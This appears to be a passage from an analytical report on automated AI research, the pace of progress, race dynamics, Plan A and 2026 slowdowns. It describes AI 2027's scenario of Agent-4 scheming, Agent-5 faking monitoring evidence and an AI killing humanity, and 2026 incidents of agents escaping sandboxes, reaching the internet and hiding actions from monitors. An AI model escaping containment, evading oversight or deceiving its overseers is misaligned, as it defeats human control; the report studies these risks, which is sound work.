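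The last column of the table shows a harsher version, in which extra AI researchers are useless without chips for their experiments. The company has enough chips to keep its AI researchers busy until its software is eight times better. After that, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the explosion becomes a spurt of about 16 months. More chips would prevent the stall, but the growth in chips would then limit how fast the software improved. The world's stock of AI computing power now doubles about every seven months. If a company's chips for experiments grew at that rate, its software would settle into doubling about every six months, however good its AI researchers were.

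Eth and Davidson consider this obstacle, along with the months it takes to train a new model from scratch, and argue that developers could work around both. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the software improves, a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments, and the fast case still holds in full.

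Critics who stress computing power reply that the results of small experiments may not hold at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest, so some improvements help only at large scale. A company with a fixed stock of chips would then have to wait for more chips before it could use those improvements, and having AI do the research would not shorten the wait.

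Confident predictions that an explosion will happen, or that it can't, depend on how well thinking substitutes for experiments, which nobody has measured directly. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to infer it from changes in the relative prices of staff and chips, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could estimate it by giving teams random amounts of each, which would be expensive, or simply by asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

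### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate each link in the loop instead of assuming that research effort rises in step with software. They ask whether the loop would produce "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the developer adds no staff or chips. It would if the product of three quantities exceeded one.

The return to research compares growth in the quality of algorithms with growth in research effort. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. There is almost no direct evidence about how much each additional point speeds up research, but given the other two quantities, it would have to be at least 15% to pass the test. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass if switching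 from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

To roughly estimate the actual speed-up per point, the team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Around the time of the first model, AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. By the time of the second, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold one. Spread over 16 points, that comes to about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

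The shortfall depends heavily on the inputs. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. A newer estimate for all stages of training, which the same paper lists, is a tenfold improvement each year. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown much faster than the calculation assumes, the threshold is higher than 15%. The METR note, written by two members of the team, describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and the team does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

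A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. With a gain of 9% and a threshold of 15%, the loop's strength is about 0.6. In the same model, such a loop would eventually multiply the progress that comes from adding staff and chips by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. If the company stopped adding staff and chips, progress would slow again. A developer can therefore report that AI has doubled its rate of progress while the loop remains well short of an explosion.

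The revenue that pays for chips creates a further loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these loops add together, so a research loop with a strength of 0.6 could pass the threshold with help from the revenue loop. Adoption would then help to decide whether AI research takes off. The revenue loop is slower than the research loop because building data centres takes longer than improving code.

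### What the developers measure

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's share in its own research. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that lines of code measure quantity and almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that their output was four times what it would be without AI, and the economists' figure comes from this poll.

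Faster coding leads to a much smaller speed-up in overall AI progress. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in engineering at 1.6 times and the speed-up in overall progress at only about 1.15. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that do not get faster limit the speed of the whole. The two numbers fit together if engineering is about a third of the work, in which case even infinitely fast engineering would speed up progress by only about 1.5 times. Anthropic has already run into this limit because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

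In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its research is automated. Epoch AI developed its scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", a model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates closely with people, and none was at AL5.

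Anthropic produced these ratings from internal documents and Slack messages, and outsiders can't check them. The index also measures how the company does its work, not how fast the work goes. A developer could hand over a quarter of its research to AI and still wait just as long for experiment results.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide what to scale up. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

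Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents now put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation, whereas in June they did less than people. The median researcher who uses coding agents consumes more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth consume more than $7,000. These figures measure activity, and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. Agents that use this much computing power also compete with experiments for chips.

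OpenAI's November update also measured how often agents succeed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents now finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. It reports that they succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. These uneven results fit Naam's calculation, from earlier OpenAI data, that agents are dependable only on very short tasks.

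The evidence on Anthropic's overall pace changed within three months. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In November, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help.

Anthropic compared its research with what its staff could do without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, so METR's result also reflects growth in staff and chips. Still, that result is a reason to think the loop has strengthened since the economists' calculation. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration, and he thinks a naive extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year.

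That extrapolation needs a steady trend, and a single doubling of pace does not establish one. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, the evidence most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might show others how to go faster. He also said that METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

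Outsiders will probably have the same difficulty with future claims. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that nearly all the evidence depends on what companies choose to release. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report other figures, such as the share of research spending that goes to computing rather than people. They also want to know whether automation speeds up safety work as much as capabilities. Anthropic's figures for one week in July partly answer this question. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power for research that AI itself carried out.

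### Checkable work and research judgement

Narayanan objects to forecasts of an explosion, arguing that these loops improve only what a computer can check automatically, which does not include creativity. An agent can try thousands of ways to make a program run faster because a clock and a few tests show which ones worked, but no such test shows whether a research question is worth a year's effort.

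Two experiments on optimising training code support part of his case. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours for a fourfold speed-up. METR gave six models a similar problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model quickly. The agents started from the code that set the project's 78th record in March 2026, which people had already heavily optimised. The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions, although each could spend up to $10,000 on computing.

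The difference in starting points probably explains much of the difference in results. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. The robot saves a lot of work on an unpicked tree but very little on one that people have already picked over. A leading AI developer's code is more like the picked-over tree, so tests that start from unoptimised code will overstate how much agents speed up the developer's research.

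A loop can also stop producing gains when it improves only part of a system. If training a model requires two equally expensive processes and AI can optimise only one of them, AI can at most halve the cost of training. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate soon in narrow skills, such as mathematics and coding, than in the broad skills that most of the economy needs. Research on algorithms could then advance quickly while the effects on other industries lagged.

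Agents have done worse when people judged the research as a whole. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the judges had already written their own answers to the same questions. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that Kirgis's team disclosed its public doubts about imminent recursive self-improvement and conceded that nobody can run such a test without bias.

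In the same month, the AI company Weco claimed experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement, citing an agent that rebuilt its own research harness in eight days without supervision. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Improving it gets more out of an existing model but doesn't create a better one, so the claim concerns a small part of the self-improvement loop.

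Anthropic's strongest evidence of better judgement comes from real research sessions. Favaro and Clark's team picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the suggestions. In November 2025 the best model beat the human choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. Picking only moments when the researcher had chosen badly favours the models. At 127 other moments, when the human choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

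People who expect a steep but continuous rise do not assume that AI will have flashes of genius. Favaro and Clark argue that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents can increasingly do. They suspect that research taste is just another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes how each leading laboratory's effective workforce might grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with most of it made up of AI agents that improve every month.

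This reply is persuasive about the next step but weaker about later ones. Narayanan's objection doesn't rule out AI doubling the pace of research, which METR thinks has nearly happened at Anthropic. But if people keep setting the direction, Amdahl's law limits the gain. Favaro and Clark estimate that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, and takes people as long as it does now, research can go at most 20 times faster, and less if chips are a constraint.

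In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 4 to 25 between March and August 2027. Coding is already automated by March, so most of the rise has to come from AI taking over the research judgement that people still supply. The evidence is thinnest for this ability, and forecasters differ most on it. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. A METR study from August 2025 asked a related question, whether growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median forecaster with a strong track record gave it 8%.

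## Racing, slowing and pausing as choices that set the pace

People decide whether to let the research loop run, however strong it is. *AI 2027* puts that decision in October 2027, when a joint committee of OpenBrain managers and government officials decides whether the company keeps using Agent-4. The two endings start from the same facts and differ because two committee members change sides.

### The vote on Agent-4

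The committee has suggestive evidence but no proof that Agent-4 is scheming. Besides the noise experiment, researchers have probes that look inside a model for signs of particular thoughts. The probes keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover in Agent-4, but they also raise false alarms. Tests on deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods could miss a scheming AI, but not that Agent-4 is one.

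But DeepCent is two months behind, so a slowdown would give up the American lead unless Washington attacked Chinese data centres or reached a treaty at the last minute. The CEO suggests a compromise of more safety training and closer monitoring for Agent-4 while the company carries on at almost full speed. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, while in the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead it to vote 6–4 to slow down.

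| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of research | Agent-4 keeps working and builds Agent-5 by November 2027 | The multiplier falls from 70 to 20, recovers by January 2028 and reaches 200 in February |
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Oversight | The committee stays, but Agent-5 designs much of the monitoring and fakes reassuring evidence | Outside researchers join, and people can read most of the early replacement's reasoning |
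| Who holds power in 2030 | A merged American and Chinese AI | A small circle of American executives and officials |

In the race ending, OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the fault. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. In November, with DeepCent three months behind, China's leader offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, but the American president refuses because his side is winning. Two years later, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty and install a shared successor loyal to neither country. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

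In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It brings in outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them in contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but any plotting would show up in its written reasoning.

OpenBrain loses its algorithmic lead by December. It stays in the race because the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to carry out the White House plan to give OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals. OpenBrain then has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, and it pulls ahead again within two months.

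The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months. How OpenBrain uses those months matters more than their number, because a model whose reasoning people can read lets the company find a training method that works. The race then resumes. In April 2028, with DeepCent close behind, some alignment researchers beg for more time and don't get it.

In *AI 2027*, the slowdown saves humanity but concentrates power in a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The 2028 election stays fair only because enough committee members vote to keep it fair. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they prefer the choice to slow down but do not endorse many of the choices made in either ending.

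Pace therefore doesn't fully meet the test for a master driver here, because a vote sets it. A small change in pace also accompanies an enormous change in outcome, mostly because the vote changes the quality of oversight too.

### Why both sides speed up

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Taking care over safety slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster.

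A simple example with invented numbers illustrates the trap. Two equally advanced developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or hasty. If they choose the same, each has an even chance of winning; otherwise, the hasty one wins. A careful winner causes a disaster 10% of the time and a hasty winner 30% of the time. Each developer values winning without a disaster at 1, its rival winning without a disaster at 0.4, and a disaster at 0.

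| Expected value to A, then B | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.28, 0.70 |
| A is hasty | 0.70, 0.28 | 0.49, 0.49 |

When both are careful, for example, each gets 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4) = 0.63, more than the 0.49 each gets when both are hasty. But if B is careful, A does better by being hasty (0.70 against 0.63). If B is hasty, A again does better by being hasty, and by a larger margin (0.49 against 0.28). The same holds for B, so both race.

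Verification can change this. Suppose the two agree to be careful, and an inspector catches a cheat with probability *p*, early enough for the other side to speed up and race on equal terms. Cheating is then worth 0.49 if the inspector catches it and 0.70 if not, an average of 0.70 − 0.21*p*. This is less than 0.63 once *p* is above one third, so inspection can be quite imperfect and still work. But it has to be fast, because detection has no effect on the race once the cheat is out of reach. At OpenBrain's multiplier of 50, a week's head start is worth about a year of ordinary research, so a deal is much easier to police before research speeds up than after.

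A lead lets A slow down only if it is large. If A would win even when careful, it gets 0.90 by being careful and 0.70 by being hasty, so it slows down without any agreement. If A is only slightly ahead and B could overtake it by cutting corners, A has to be hasty too. OpenBrain's two-month lead is too small for it to slow down safely, but the president's seizure of rival data centres brings it closer to being large enough.

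Caring less about who wins also helps. If each side valued a safe win by its rival at 0.6 instead of 0.4, mutual care would be worth 0.72 and cheating would still be worth 0.70. Each side would then stay careful if it expected the other to, but it would still race if it expected a race.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman let teams choose any level of care *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that a win by that team ends safely. Let Δ be the leader's head start, measured as the amount of extra care it can take before the follower draws level. Let *e* be what a team loses when its rival wins safely instead of itself, which is 0.6 in the first example. To overtake a leader with care *s*, the follower must cut its own care to just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long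 as

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

When *e* is 0.6, a leader with a head start of 0.2 can set its level of care at only about 0.33, which means a two-in-three chance of disaster. Doubling the head start to 0.4 doubles the level of care, and a head start of 0.6 allows the leader to be fully careful.

The paper also finds, surprisingly, that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is equally capable has a clear reason to cut corners on safety. Openness without an agreement can therefore make a race more dangerous.

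All of this assumes that both sides see the danger. If the two developers in the table believed that haste carried the same 10% risk as care, they would expect 0.63 from a hasty race too, and neither would see any reason to negotiate. OpenBrain's managers in the race ending come close to believing this, so the weak evidence about Agent-4 matters as much as the Chinese threat.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, released a scenario called *AI 2040*. It describes a "Plan A" in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

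Kokotajlo explained the plan's principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published. Under it, a president who faces the decision in 2028 or 2029 makes a deal with China to buy time. Research continues at a regular pace, with progress every year but no intelligence explosion. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that lets each country take its time without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

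The first mechanism is a limit on automated AI research. The deal bans the rapid research feedback loop, and a joint consortium steers developers towards improving their models mainly through larger training runs instead of better algorithms. Inspectors can count chips, but algorithms are information and spread easily. If improvement depends mainly on chips, governments can control its speed by controlling the chip supply.

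Developers also have to publish what happens in the data centres that train the most advanced models, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers stay private. Researchers everywhere can then look for dangerous practices, and no company can build up a secret lead. Faster research doesn't widen the gap between two companies if both have equally good AI help, and Plan A aims for several companies in several countries to reach similar capabilities.

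Publishing the best algorithms also helps cheats, so the plan depends on keeping chips away from them. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the scenario, lists 98.5% of chips as jointly tracked, in audited data centres called whitesites. If the world's stock of AI computing power kept doubling every seven months, the untracked 1.5% would equal the whole world's stock about three and a half years earlier. A secret project that gathered all the untracked chips could do a great deal, especially with up-to-date algorithms, but it would be far behind the legal projects.

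Capability rises quickly in the early 2030s under this regime. In the mid-2030s the signatories pause at models about as capable as human geniuses to do alignment research. They then deploy millions of these systems, and superintelligence follows in 2040. The pause also has a practical deadline because, according to the summary, in about ten years someone could build useful computing power that nobody can track. A deal from 2029 would reach that deadline at about the time the scenario allows superintelligence.

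The final mechanism destroys computing power built since the deal if either side leaves, for example through kill switches that the rival controls. This lowers the value of cheating in the payoff table, even for a side with a head start, because the cheat loses many of the chips it needs to use that lead.

### The alternatives to a deal

*AI 2040* also has a Plan S, a complete halt. It needs much of the same chip tracking as Plan A and assumes that governments would keep giving up the benefits of better AI for as long as the halt lasted. Governments give up less under Plan A because AI keeps improving and people keep using it. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 stresses that the treaty slows the race while still advancing research on aligning and controlling AI.

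Governments could instead try to win the race. A national project depends on one country getting far enough ahead to control AI worldwide, and on solving alignment at racing speed. Sabotage depends on attacks holding a rival back without starting a war. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks reduce DeepCent's pace by 25% and later 40%, which helps OpenBrain but doesn't stop the race. Leaving companies mostly alone depends on either the danger being small or companies slowing down when they need to, even if they lose the lead.

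Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the plan depends on a joint regime with China. In the story, the US government realises that it has lost control, but its analysts insist that if America slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. The regime is meant to rule out that outcome, which is the cell of the payoff table in which A is careful and B is hasty.

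### Objections to Plan A

Many objections concern politics. One reader of the announcement thinks the plan assumes that American leaders will share the AI safety community's outlook by 2028. They would have to believe that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from China policy, whereas most politicians treat these as separate subjects. The same reader asks why a frightened government would leave the companies in private hands, since it has the legal power to take them over and voters dislike them. If leaders believe superintelligence is as dangerous as the plan says, private ownership looks unlikely to last, and if they don't, they have no reason to make a deal.

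The objection is serious because the plan's outcome depends on who owns the systems. *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending already includes a soft nationalisation and leaves a few people in charge. Plan A aims to spread capability among many companies, so a government takeover would preserve the delay but defeat that aim.

One reader of Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten called the assumption that the United States makes only good decisions fantastical, and another called the plan a "wish-list". The AI Futures Project says in its announcement that the plan is what it thinks should happen and is plausible enough to aim for. That answers the complaint that the plan is a bad forecast, but leaves open whether a government that follows only half of it would be better off than one that ignores it. The information result in *Racing to the precipice* suggests that following half could go badly if developers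 publish their research but nobody limits the race.

Verification is different because engineers can work on it in advance. The summary of Plan A estimates that it would take one to two years to develop technology that lets each country check the other without trusting it. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and the deal is made in 2029, that work has to start before the deal. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a slowdown need not wait for new technology, and proposes that both countries give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. Auditors could start sooner, and the one-third threshold in the example suggests that they need not catch everything. But access to known companies would not reveal undeclared projects, which chip tracking is meant to detect. Auditors could make a short slowdown possible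 while engineers develop the technology needed for a longer one.

Another reader of Alexander's post asked how the plan should change if AI progressed at a different rate, but accepted that the question could wait. If automated research runs into steep diminishing returns, superintelligence might not arrive until the late 2030s even without the treaty. The treaty would then bring little delay, while the world would still bear the burden of inspections, chip tracking and kill switches. If automated research speeds up progress more than the scenario assumes, a deal in 2029 could come too late. A plan that set its limits by measured progress would handle both cases better, though the parties would have to agree on the measure.

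### Calls to slow down in 2026

Many of the people who would have to slow AI development say they want the option. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers.

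The signatories made this request without promising to slow down. It is exactly what people facing the payoffs in the table would ask for, since each prefers a slower race but only if the others slow too. The request is also easy to make, because it commits no company to anything until the tools exist.

Amodei went a little further in September with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged to match it. Evaluators hardly slow a company down, so it can accept them without losing its lead. The other two steps require rivals to agree.

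### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies paused some work on their own in 2026, mainly after their AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The last column of the table shows roughly how many points on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be lost if all progress stopped for the length of each pause, at the index's usual rate of 14 points a year.

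| Decision | What stopped | For how long | Largest expected loss on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | About 1 point for four weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | 0.4 points |
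| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned October public release | Open-ended | None, if internal work continued |

OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic described its measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

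The September pause came closest to a real halt of the research loop because it covered internal use as well as training. It began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training and internal use on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed before restarting.

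OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A rival trying to match the pause would have learned three weeks late that it had ended, and could not have checked whether the repairs justified restarting.

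No index of pace shows the effects of these pauses. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch index is seven points wide, many times the loss from any of them. At one doubling every four months, an 11-day stop shortens the expected METR time horizon by about 6%, which is also far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates for recent models. The August pause fell within the year in which METR found Anthropic's progress accelerating.

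Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Without that release, a chart of public models shows slower progress, even if the pace of capability progress hasn't changed.

Moreover, a short pause gives up little progress only while research runs at something like its present speed. An eleven-day pause gives up about three weeks of ordinary research at a multiplier of 2, but a year and a half at OpenBrain's multiplier of 50. The 2026 pauses therefore show that leading companies will stop for days or weeks after an incident when they lose little progress by stopping. They are weak evidence about the decision in *AI 2027*, where the committee expects to lose the race if it pauses.

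### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI risks by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. Donald Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

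Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI was an agreement, described by Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. China also promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards. When asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

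None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could still become useful for a later deal, because fast detection makes an agreement hold in the payoff example. But the channel relies on each government to report its own incidents, and Plan A's designers want checks that work without trust.

The race over chips intensified three days before the summit, when the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the military agreement would not affect competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Tighter controls might well lengthen that lead. But in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a longer lead makes the race safer only if the leader uses it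 to take more care, and neither government committed to that in Shenzhen.

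## Public opposition and regulation as brakes on development

The public can change the pace of AI, as company managers and presidents can. People whose electricity bills rise, or who fear losing their jobs to software, can complain, vote or sue, and officials may respond with restrictions. Some restrictions affect development and others affect use. If a county refuses a data centre, developers have less computing power than they planned, and their next models may come later. If a state forbids employers to fire anyone based solely on an AI system's decision, models improve just as fast but firms do less with them.

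Each effect also contributes to the other. Lower use brings in less revenue to pay for chips. A company that runs short of chips has to choose between training new models and serving customers, so the first sign of a blocked data centre may be higher prices or tighter usage limits.

### What people object to

Americans were wary of AI before data centres became an election issue. When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 adults in June 2025, half said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Agreeing with that statement required nothing of respondents, but by 2026 pollsters were asking about something more concrete, data centres near their homes.

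| Pollster | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | December 2025 | Preferred neighbours | People would rather live near a prison or a nuclear plant than a data centre |
| Gallup | May 2026 | A data centre in the local area | 7 in 10 opposed |
| CBS News | Summer 2026 | A new data centre in the area | Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than 2 to 1 |
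| AP-NORC and the University of Chicago | Summer 2026 | Limiting the number of new data centres | About 6 in 10 in favour |
| Heatmap | August 2026 | Data centres in the neighbourhood | 75% opposed |
| AP Voter Poll | November 2026 | A new data centre in the community | About three-quarters opposed |

Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* reports the first two results, and Philadelphia magazine's *Suburban Philadelphians Are Fighting Against Data Centers. Can They Win?* (2026) reports the Heatmap result. The AP Voter Poll is by far the largest, with about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Opposition may have risen slightly over the year, but the polls word their questions differently and the November poll covers only voters, so a difference of a few points means little.

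WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* reports that a majority in the AP-NORC survey were very or extremely concerned about data centres' effects on local electricity prices or water supplies. People can have these concerns about living costs and their neighbourhood without any opinion on how capable AI will become. The same article notes that cloud computing, not AI, is still the main use of American data centres, so some of the buildings people oppose would have done little for AI research.

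### From complaint to blocked project

In King of Prussia, a suburb of Philadelphia, residents' complaints led the township to reject a data-centre campus of 4.6 million square feet proposed by the developer Brian O'Neill. Residents spent the spring and summer arguing at township meetings about noise and generator fumes, and in August the township's supervisors voted unanimously against the plan. O'Neill withdrew an appeal in October, but his lawyer told Philadelphia magazine that he was still suing the township to force approval. He also has another proposal pending nearby.

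National counts of "blocked or delayed" projects probably include many that could come back in this way. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports that local groups blocked or delayed as much in the first quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025, and that the number of groups had doubled to 833. For the second quarter, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 45 projects worth $68 billion, citing Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that $64 billion of investment was halted in the third quarter. The value of the projects stopped was therefore highest in the first quarter, but cancellations doubled in the third, and cancelled projects are less likely to return than delayed ones.

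Opposition outside the United States is also organised. *It's not just the U.S., the movement against data centers is global* (Sherlock, 2026) cites a monitoring group's count of more than 70 European projects that authorities rejected or restricted in the first four months of 2026. Spanish campaigners told Sherlock they had copied the idea of crowdfunding legal bills from activists in Britain.

More than 500 American jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums on data centres before the November elections, according to Truthout. The most important pause was in Texas, which accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had called the state the epicentre of AI development, but in August 2026 he suspended approvals of new data centres.

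### What part AI played in the November elections

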